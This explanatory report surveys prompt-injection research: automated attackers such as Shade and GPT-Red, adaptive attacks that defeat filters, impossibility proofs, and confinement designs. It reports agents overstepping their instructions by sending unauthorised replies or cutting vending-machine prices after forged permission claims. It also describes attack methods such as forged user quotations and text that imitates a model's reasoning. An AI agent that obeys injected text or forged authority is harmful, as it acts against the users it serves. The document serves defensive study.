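The paper shows that these defences can fail, but not what resources an attacker would need to defeat them. The researchers deliberately assumed plentiful computing power. They also gave the search access to each classifier's confidence score, which is realistic for a classifier that attackers can run on their own computers but less so for Google's proprietary Model Armor. They say the success rates can't be compared between defences, because they tested each defence using its inventors' procedure.

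Anthropic's auto mode is more elaborate than most of the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but they did not test a classifier of actions like Anthropic's, so it is still unclear whether auto mode would withstand such attacks.

### The same 40 scenarios with a better attacker

Comparing the two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, is close to a controlled experiment on how much the results depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the original version on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newest models in the same scenarios. It trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published both sets of results in September 2026. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario, and, in brackets,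 how many of the 40 scenarios the attacker broke at least once.

| Model | Original Shade, no probes | Original Shade, with probes | Longer-trained Shade, no probes | Longer-trained Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
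| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.61% (29) | 0.42% (12) | 84.94% (40) | 17.00% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.15% (4) | 0.20% (7) | 40.30% (40) | 37.51% (40) |

Training the attacker for longer raised its success rate against Opus 5 without probes from about 2.7% to 90%. Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the original attacker, but much less robust than Fable 5.1 against the longer-trained one.

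The Opus and Fable figures are harder to interpret because misuse classifiers reroute some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 is the simplest case because none of its requests were rerouted in the original test. Its attack success rate rose about 65-fold in the second test with thinking on, and more than 250-fold with thinking off. Readers who saw only the original 0.15% success rate might reasonably have thought Sonnet 5 was close to safe for coding.

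Anthropic regards the longer-trained attacker as a stress test and says its results don't represent what real attackers would achieve. Both versions of the attacker practised on the scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but it applies less to a coding agent that anyone can subscribe to, because the attacker can rehearse on a private copy first. The attacker still wouldn't know the victim's files or request.

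The probes cut the longer-trained attacker's success rate by about four-fifths on Opus 5 and by more than three-quarters on Fable 5.1, but by only a fifth on Sonnet 5 with thinking on. This may be because an attack subtle enough to work on Sonnet 5 is also hard for a probe to detect. On every model, the attacker still broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios with the probes running. The tests left out the action classifier that auto mode adds, so a customer using the default settings in Anthropic's coding agent has more protection than the tests included.

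Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* as moderately more capable, and the September figures may not apply to it.

### Did Fable 5.1 answer only the easier requests?

All of the longer-trained attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came on requests that were rerouted to Opus 4.8, which were about 64% of the total. Dividing the overall success rate by that share gives a success rate of about 89% on the rerouted requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. With the original attacker, it had answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked either.

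The 2,826 requests were not a random sample, because a classifier that looks for signs of hacking determined which requests reached Fable 5.1. If they had been a fair sample of independent attacks, their success rate against Fable 5.1 itself would very probably be below about 0.11%. But an injected order to steal credentials or run hostile code may well look like hacking, so the requests that got through could contain the weaker attacks or, equally, the better disguised ones, which Nasr and colleagues found so effective against filters.

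The totals in both tests fit roughly one request per attempt. Each scenario had 200 attempts, and the attacker failed completely in only two of the 40 scenarios, so those two could account for at most about 400 of the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered. At least about 2,400 therefore came from scenarios where the attacker succeeded through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 wasn't just getting the scenarios that nobody could break, although the individual attacks it saw may still have been weaker.

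Some attacks succeeded against its predecessor, Fable 5, when it answered them directly, so the classifier doesn't remove everything dangerous. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports older figures from Anthropic's June system card, from before rerouting affected the results. In the coding test, the attack success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 figure matches the one Anthropic later gave for that model with probes, so both June figures probably include probes. In September, when nearly all of Fable 5's requests went to Opus 4.8, its rate with probes was 2.42%.

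This suggests that Fable 5 was about five times as hard to fool as the model standing in for it, but that some attacks on it still succeeded. The same is probably true of Fable 5.1, with a wider gap. Replaying the 2,826 attacks against Opus 4.8 would test this directly. If about 89% of them succeeded there too, then they weren't easier to stop, and Fable 5.1's own resistance would explain why it stopped them.

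Rerouting requests to a weaker model when they trigger the misuse classifier may help attackers. An attacker who learned what triggers the classifier could try to trigger it on purpose and then target the weaker model.

### When more attacks make worse training material

The usual response to a strong automated attacker is to train the agent on the attacks it finds. He et al. tested whether finding more attacks leads to a more robust agent. They ran two published reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open models on 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked much stronger on Qwen3-4B, where it broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

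The researchers then trained fresh copies of the models on each collection. They used either reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, or imitation, in which the agent copies recorded examples of good behaviour. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attack methods that neither collection had used, and recorded the success rate of the best attack method.

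| Model and training | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after PISmith's attacks | Utility after RL-Hammer's attacks | Utility after PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.64% | 60.82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.90% | 25.77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.46% | 16.49% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.48% | 53.61% |

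In three of the four cases, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. This is weak evidence on its own, because the largest gap is 19 tasks against 11, a difference that chance would produce roughly one time in ten, and the other three gaps are only one or two tasks. Zorz says the team picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The comparison is also between two attackers' collections, so it doesn't show that training made any agent easier to hijack than it would have been without training.

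He and colleagues' explanation is more persuasive than the scores. Rewarding an attacker for each success gives it no incentive to find a second trick once the first one works. Both attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, include a bonus for variety, but it measures differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that their model earned it by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. To measure variety of method, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies, and tested how well those strategies accounted for attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving, or got slightly worse, after the first 50 of its 250 training steps.

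When the researchers rewarded an attacker for strategies it had not used before, its collection reached about 0.60. They also gave the agent feedback on individual words and actions during training, instead of one mark for the whole task. Attackers with about 250 tries per task succeeded against agents trained this way on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. The improved Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before any training. Because the attacker and the training method both changed, the variety of attacks may explain only part of the improvement.

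Imitation made Llama 3.1 8B fairly hard to hijack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 40.21% to about 16%. An agent can learn to stop working whenever a document looks suspicious.

Repetition is a long-known weakness of automated attackers. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker that was rewarded for differing from its past attempts. But *AutoPI* (2026) finds that most later prompt injection attackers are still designed mainly to achieve a high success rate with few queries, and that variety is a secondary goal.

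### Automated red-teaming as a race

OpenAI is trying to find attacks on its own systems before outsiders do. Fortune (2025) quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as hoping to "stay ahead of our adversaries" through automated red-teaming, reinforcement learning and rapid response. The company's first public example was the automated attacker that found the resignation-letter email attack in Atlas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, it could send each draft attack to a simulator and get back a full record of the target's reasoning and actions. After a subsequent update, the browser agent detected the hostile email and asked the user what to do.

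Its successor, GPT-Red, is much larger. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that they used about as much computing power on it as OpenAI uses on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. GPT-Red trains at the same time as a group of defending models. In each round, it gets a defender's task and one place to write an attack, such as an email or a file. It tests drafts on the defender and submits one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

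This meets one of the demands in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, who also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, had drawn from earlier work on image recognition. Training on a set of old attacks tends not to generalise, but training against attacks that improve along with the defender does give some robustness, at least to the kinds of attack the training explores. OpenAI also ran into the repetition problem. With a single defender, early versions of GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses forced it to look for attacks that worked on each. The evidence of variety in the GPT-Red paper is the researchers' own reading of the attacks and the fact that attacks tailored to one of nine defenders often failed on the others. The paper doesn't report a count of distinct strategies like the one He and colleagues made.

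According to OpenAI's summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), its automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for the human participants. Less than a year earlier, people had beaten the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The two comparisons count success differently, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. But a developer can now run something like an expert red team continuously.

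GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders over a chat service and setting prices. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation before attacking the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

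Training on these attacks has made OpenAI's models more robust to them. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. They succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's success rate in the copied competition fell with each release and is below 4% for GPT-5.6. The much-quoted figure of 0.05% is for direct injection, so it is weak evidence of how the models handle hostile emails. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the models' ordinary abilities.

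Most of these scores are for attacks by GPT-Red, the attacker used to train the model. For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of work, including coding, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set, though grading errors make 100% unattainable on some sets. It also resisted all the human attacks saved from the late-2025 competition. But on Gray Swan's set from the following quarter, GPT 5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5. The training seems to have worked very well against last year's attacks and OpenAI's own, but much less well against new attacks from elsewhere.

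Access favours the defender in some ways. OpenAI's attackers can see a target's whole record of actions, and often the probability it gave to each word, while an outsider usually sees only what the agent did. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red to itself, but Ye and colleagues independently found and published one of its discoveries, attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. Outsiders can also build on published attackers such as PISmith, and *AutoPI* mentions a method that works up through increasingly robust targets until it can attack leading commercial models.

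Timing favours the attacker, because a model's weights stay the same until the next update and outsiders can study it until then. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar during training, where later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. New releases do come quickly, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection test as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. But the attacks on GPT-5.1 that imitate reasoning still sometimes work on GPT-5.6, so patching has reduced that weakness but not removed it.

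### The effort behind each successful attack

If defences were improving faster than attacks, each successful attack should take more effort over time. The simplest measure of that effort is the average number of attempts per success, which is one divided by the success rate per attempt. The figures below are for two Claude models in September 2026.

| Attacker | Attempts per success, Opus 5 | Attempts per success, Fable 5.1 |
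|---|---|---|
| Attacks reused from Gray Swan's competitions | 250 | 1,400 |
| Original Shade, coding | 37 | 11 |
| Longer-trained Shade, coding | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Longer-trained Shade, coding, with probes | 5.5 | 7.8 |

The first row includes work other than coding, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest. Even so, the attacker affects the result far more than the model does. Defences are clearly improving against reused attacks. In the 2025 competition, people needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5, then the most robust model, and attacks from later contests need even more attempts against the newest models. But Gray Swan eliminated this apparent progress in coding just by training its attacker for longer.

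Counting attempts also leaves out most of the cost. Gray Swan doesn't say what the longer training cost, and it might be far more than an ordinary criminal would spend. Once trained, though, such an attacker can keep producing attacks cheaply. Human attackers in the 2025 competition produced 8,648 successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, a rough price of less than five dollars each. Most participants probably worked for little or nothing, so hiring them would have cost more.

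Attackers' methods now need fewer attempts too. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a gradient method from 2023, queries the target 256,000 times to produce one short string of text. The searches by He and colleagues used about 250 attempts per task, with a small open model writing the attacks. The targets and goals differ, so this isn't strictly a thousandfold improvement, but people without a laboratory's budget can now run adaptive attacks.

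OpenAI's falling success rates come from testing improving models against a roughly constant attacker, while the two Shade tests use a stronger attacker on the same models. In practice, both change at once. To show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, a laboratory would have to report how much effort the best available attacker needs for its first success against each new agent with all the usual safeguards on. Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's includes that figure.

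## Arguments that no complete defence can exist

Adaptive attackers have beaten many defences, but that doesn't show that every possible defence would fail. Three papers from 2026 try to prove something close to that stronger claim. One is about filters that rewrite incoming text, one about how language models represent text, and one about claims that an agent has no way to check. The last argument is the strongest. The other two papers prove much less than their titles and abstracts suggest.

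### The defence trilemma

In *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues consider a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Ideally, the filter would be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave safe prompts unchanged, and be complete (every prompt it outputs is safe). They prove that no filter can meet all three conditions if the prompts form a connected space, which roughly means a space in one piece. They checked the proofs by computer.

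Formally, each prompt x has a danger score f(x), which also varies continuously. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe, and prompts that score above it are unsafe. The filter D turns x into D(x). If there are both safe and unsafe prompts, then some prompt z satisfies

f(z) = τ and D(z) = z

In other words, a prompt exactly on the threshold passes through unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues call this boundary fixation.

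For example, suppose the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each point's danger score is its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter has to leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. A continuous filter can't jump at 0.5, so it has to leave 0.5 unchanged too. The score there isn't below the threshold, so the filter isn't complete.

This is a very small failure. Suppose the filter reflects every prompt above 0.5 to the other side, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. This filter is continuous, leaves every safe prompt alone and makes every unsafe prompt safe. The defence is incomplete only at exactly 0.5, which the filter leaves unchanged. A cautious designer could keep every output below 0.5 by reflecting from 0.49 instead, but this would unnecessarily change some prompts between 0.49 and 0.5. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, a page on the project's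 website, acknowledges that the theorem is harmless in practice if the model behaves acceptably at the threshold.

A stronger theorem in the same paper shows that a whole region of prompts can stay unsafe after filtering, but it needs another condition:

G > ℓ(K + 1)

Here G is how steeply danger rises at the boundary, ℓ is the most that danger can change per unit of distance the filter moves a prompt, and K limits how much the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts. On the line, the reflecting filter has G = 1, ℓ = 1 and K = 1, so the condition fails. It holds only when the filter moves prompts in directions that do little to reduce the danger.

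The researchers illustrated this with prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they scored on a grid by how indirectly each prompt asked for unsafe content and how much authority it claimed. The test is closer to jailbreaking than to indirect injection. They then built a smooth filter that moved prompts almost at right angles (89.5°) to the direction in which danger falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three of the 82 filled cells would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. The researchers also tried discontinuous filters, which jump towards safety. With a maximum jump of one grid step, 55 cells stayed unsafe, and with a maximum of eight, none did.

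### Whether text is a connected space

A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so there are gaps between prompts, and none lies halfway between "send" and "delete". If the real prompts on the line sat only at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and so on, with none at 0.5, the reflecting filter would make all of them safe. Bhatt and colleagues give an even simpler counterexample with just two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A filter that turns both into the safe one has all three properties.

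They reply that any finite set of prompts and scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, and that the theorem applies to every such extension. That is correct, but the prompt that the filter fails to fix may be a point that the extension added, and no attacker can type those points.

*Formal Framework*, another page on the project's website, defends continuity as a mild requirement that nearly identical prompts receive nearly identical treatment. It's not clear that a filter should meet this requirement. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, so a good filter should sometimes treat two prompts very differently because of one word.

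The paper also has a version for finite sets, which needs no assumption about gaps. Suppose a filter leaves safe texts unchanged and turns a hostile email into one of them. The email and that safe text then produce the same output, so a complete filter has to lose information. This applies to real text, but it's hardly an objection, because the filter is meant to discard the hostile part. Developers should therefore look for signs of attack before the filter runs, since those signs won't be in the text the model receives.

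### Filters that refuse

The theorem covers only continuous filters, so it doesn't rule out one that can refuse prompts. On the line, such a filter could leave safe prompts, those below 0.5, unchanged and replace all others with 0, which stands for a refusal. Every output would then be safe, but the filter wouldn't be continuous because its output would jump at 0.5. A classifier has the same kind of jump once a developer gives it a cut-off, even if its score varies smoothly.

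The researchers explicitly exempt from the trilemma systems that can reject an input, filters on the model's output, changes to the model's training and review by people. These exemptions cover most of the defences that companies use, including Anthropic's classifier of actions and OpenAI's training against automated attackers. The trilemma therefore rules out one way of achieving elimination, but not elimination itself, confinement or a tolerable rate.

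The trilemma takes the danger score as given, but a filter that refuses unsafe inputs still has to identify them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) addresses this problem with a proof based on time-lock puzzles, which are encoded messages that take a certain number of computing steps to open. The steps must be done in sequence, so extra computers don't help. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. If such puzzles exist, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. The result covers filters that refuse, but the models are ones constructed for the proof. It does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, or to a check on the agent's actions.

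Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to make the broader argument that every policy will let some hostile prompts through. The theorem shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. NIST, the American standards institute where Vassilev works, presents the argument as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust.

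The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. Vassilev's unprovable truth is that no program below a certain length can output a particular forbidden prompt. A checker might recognise the prompt as forbidden without being able to prove this. The proof also can't show that every guardrail fails, because it doesn't assume that a guardrail must be useful, and one that blocks every prompt stops every attack. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it.

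### The inseparability result

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible because of how language models represent text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and it uses the same conversion for the user's orders and a stranger's email. According to the paper, a model built this way can't reliably recover where text came from.

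The researchers define security as "semantic-faithful control". Let s be the trusted instructions, and let u and u′ be two pieces of untrusted text with the same meaning. The model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse or which tool to use, must then be the same for both:

if u ≡ u′, then control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

An email ordering the inbox agent to forward a month of messages would need to have the same effect whether it was written in English, another language or a simple code.

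Meeting this definition is not the same as resisting prompt injection. An agent that obeys the forwarding order in every wording meets it, while an agent that never forwards anything violates it if a spelling mistake in an email makes it slightly more likely to open the calendar. Even a valid proof that no model can meet the definition therefore wouldn't show that attackers can always hijack an agent.

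The proof combines three results, which concern the origin of text, its influence on decisions and the limits of training.

**Origin.** Suppose someone sees one of the model's internal states and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two groups of states. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a distance of 0.9, the best guesser would still be wrong 5% of the time.

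The formula is standard, so the argument depends on whether the groups overlap. They must overlap for single tokens, because a word like "the" has the same embedding everywhere. Pant and colleagues found that between 62% and 82% of the vocabulary of system prompts also appears in users' messages, depending on the model. But a model isn't limited to single tokens when classifying the origin of text, because each state in its later layers also reflects the surrounding text, including the role tags. Those later states are the ones that matter, and the paper assumes that the groups overlap there too.

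The researchers support this assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the statistical distance between states from system prompts and states from user messages, which was 0.61 at the first layer, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer. They conclude that the groups never separate fully. However, this measure can stay well below its maximum even when the groups don't overlap, if each group is spread out. Ye and colleagues' finding that text in a user's style still registers as user text under a tool tag is better evidence of confusion, but it concerns particular models, not every model that could be built.

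Pant and colleagues also argue that role tags can't solve the problem, because an attacker can include forged tags in an email. But the program that assembles the prompt can remove or alter any tags in incoming text before the model sees it, so the complete prompt contains enough information to work out where each passage came from. Whether the model learns to use that information reliably depends on its training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

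Untrusted text has to affect the internal states from which the model chooses its actions, because an agent whose states didn't depend on an email couldn't summarise it. But this doesn't mean an attacker can choose the action. When the researchers tried five types of attack on two small models, both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of the replies but, as the researchers acknowledge, not the decision to refuse.

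**Training.** An attacker can reword an order in endlessly many ways, and developers can train a model on only a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. This is also correct, but it doesn't support the last step of the main proof, which is that a defence will make the wrong decision on some wording. A calculator that has passed a thousand tests isn't guaranteed to get the next sum right, but it may still never get one wrong.

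The remaining claim is that developers can't prove they have eliminated prompt injection just by training a model and testing it on examples. They might still eliminate it without being able to prove it, or prove it by some other method. The paper also exempts models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which an outside program decides which tools may run, so it doesn't rule out confinement. Nor does it set a lower limit on how often attacks succeed.

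### When the attack is a false statement

The third argument doesn't depend on how the model works. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. Even without a disguised order, the email is a problem because the agent lacks the information to tell whether the claim is true. If it accepts every such claim, anyone can get a refund, and if it ignores them all, it will turn down people whose refunds were approved.

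The researchers analyse such cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether it is proper to pass on information. They specify the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the condition on which it may be passed on. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist with the patient's consent, but sending them to the patient's employer would normally violate the norms.

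Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from passing on information to taking actions. In their account, a prompt injection usually works by giving the agent a false value for one of the five items. The refund email gives a false condition, because the approval it mentions doesn't exist. A message made to look as if it came from the user gives a false sender. An attacker can also influence the agent's judgement without falsifying any of the five items, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting.

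The formal version compares two possible situations. In one, the department head approved the refund. In the other, the attacker invented the approval. If the agent has the same evidence in both, including the results of any checks, it must pay with the same probability p in both. So

P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the genuine claimant) = p + (1 − p) = 1

The probability of paying a false claim, the probability of refusing a genuine one, or both must be at least 50%. For example, an agent that pays a tenth of the false claims also refuses nine-tenths of the genuine ones.

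This proof is valid, and it applies to a person, a simple program or a language model of any ability. Its conclusion depends on the premise that the two situations look the same after all the checks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that they haven't proved this for any particular deployment, and that a trusted source of the truth would remove the problem. They argue informally that such cases will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because an attacker can invent any number of situations and each method of checking covers only some of them.

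Where the premise holds, the argument rules out eliminating prompt injection for an agent that is also expected to act on every genuine request. It could still be eliminated for an agent that refuses whenever it can't check whether a request is genuine, but that agent will fail at some legitimate work.

### How current models handle claims of permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how agents handle such statements. They had a language model generate 4,200 pairs of business emails, each pair identical except for one clause. The clause said in one email that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine.

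Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, couldn't distinguish the versions. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random email of the suspicious kind above a random neutral one. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, and guessing would score 0.5. This isn't surprising, because the classifiers detect the typical vocabulary of injections, which the researchers had excluded, and they were given only the email and not the user's request. Someone could probably train a classifier to detect claims of permission, but it would flag true claims as well.

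The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version of it trained with SecAlign to resist injections. The table shows how often each agent sent a reply. The correct figure was 0% when the user had asked only for a summary.

| Model | User wants a summary, neutral email | User wants a summary, email claims permission | User authorises replies, neutral email | User authorises replies, email claims permission |
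|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| With SecAlign training | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The training made unauthorised replies much more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that it may have taught the model to react only to familiar attack patterns, or may have conflicted with standing instructions that let the agent act when appropriate, but they didn't test either explanation. The false claim itself raised the rate of unauthorised replies by only three or four percentage points. Most of the unauthorised replies came from agents that overstepped their instructions even when the email was neutral.

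SecAlign also made the model less likely to report injections. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither the original model nor the SecAlign version sent anything. But when the researchers asked the models to report suspicious content, the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version only 54.6%.

The original emails obtained an unauthorised reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had another copy of the same model rewrite the emails, with advice from a judge after each failure. This adaptive attack had up to 15 tries in each of three separate runs per scenario, and it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The first rewritten email worked in 61.4% of cases, so the feedback was often unnecessary, but the researchers had already told the attacking model which kinds of deception were likely to work on the agent.

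The most common successful method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The agent had correctly treated the original claim as coming from a stranger, but it took the forged quotation as an instruction from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The 96.7% figure looks worse than it is because the test counted any reply as a success, even a harmless acknowledgement, and the agent had instructions to act directly without asking the user. The forged quotations are also poor examples of claims that nobody can check, because an agent with access to the user's sent mail could look for the original message. The experiment therefore shows that current agents accept claims they could have checked, which is easier to fix than the problem in the theorem.

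Attacks that were allowed to use only persuasion, not invented permission, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They reached a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2, though the attacking model sometimes broke this rule.

Further experiments involved no attacker. In one, a colleague's email combined an authorised task with a request to send an outsider a message the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user had explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. In another experiment, agents were less likely to carry out a request that went beyond their authority if they had already seen legitimate requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0%. Clear limits and more context therefore help a great deal, although limits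 that are too broad also block useful work.

### Checking claims outside the text

The obvious reply to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is to check the claim against a source the attacker can't edit. The refund agent could look for the department head's approval in the company's expense system and ignore any claim of approval in the email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly treats prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, and argues that filtering hostile text without limiting the agent's authority addresses only the symptom.

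Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an attacker can invent more kinds of claim than anyone can check. But a designer needs to check only the claims that would authorise a dangerous action. If the payment program accepts only approvals recorded in the expense system, a false claim in an email can't authorise a payment. People whose approval is real but unrecorded have to wait until someone records it. That delay may be a minor problem for payments, but it would be a much bigger one for an executive's assistant, whose work depends on hundreds of informal understandings that no system records.

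The agent can also ask the user, but then it is no longer taking that high-stakes action autonomously, and the user may be deceived too. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks on coding agents that forge a comment's authorship, so that an attacker's command appears to come from the project's maintainer. The agents asked for confirmation before running the command, but their explanations repeated the false attribution. The paper predicts that users would probably approve, but does not measure whether they do.

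Confinement is compatible with all three arguments, because its guarantees don't require the model to recognise an attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that certain agents leak nothing extra through injected instructions, even if the model obeys them, as long as the surrounding program withdraws the relevant tools in time.

The proof also shows where deception remains possible. If a user tells an agent to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, a stranger with no intention of meeting can get the calendar by requesting a meeting. Dongol counts the agent as secure because a genuine request would have revealed the same information.

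### Rare errors and human assistants

Impossibility proofs are about the worst case, so they don't show how often attacks will succeed. Suppose one refund claim in a thousand is false and each false claim costs $500. If the agent pays every claim, the average loss is 50 cents per claim, and most companies would accept that to avoid refusing 999 honest people. If people learn that the agent pays every claim and one claim in ten becomes false, the loss rises to $50 per claim, and checking starts to look worthwhile. The proofs hold in both cases, so they don't rule out a tolerable rate of successful attacks.

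OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it limits the refunds the worker can give. OpenAI argues that spotting a well-written injection is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It cites a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which an email about a company restructuring claimed that the assistant was fully authorised to look up and process employees' profiles. The attack worked half the time in testing.

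The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. That is a good objection when the model mistakes a stranger's text for the user's, which few human assistants would do and which better training or design might prevent. It doesn't apply to the refund email, because a human assistant who couldn't reach the department head or look up the approval would be in the same position as the agent.

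OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person does. That may well be true of lies that are inconsistent or conflict with something the model knows, but it can't be true when the honest email and the false one are identical, because the model then has no way to tell them apart.

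## Agent designs that come with a security guarantee

If an agent can't always tell a false email from an honest one, its designer can assume that some emails will fool it and limit what happens next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must have no way to trigger a harmful action. In this approach, called confinement, the guarantee comes from ordinary software around the model. In published tests, agents built this way stop nearly every attack but also fail at many legitimate tasks. The strictest designs don't suit agents that choose each step after reading the result of the last.

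### Planning before reading

In the strictest pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model only chooses actions from a fixed list and never receives their results. A customer service agent like this could send customers a link to their last order or point them to the password settings. Hostile text in the order database would never reach the model. But the developer has to define every action in advance, which leaves the model little to do.

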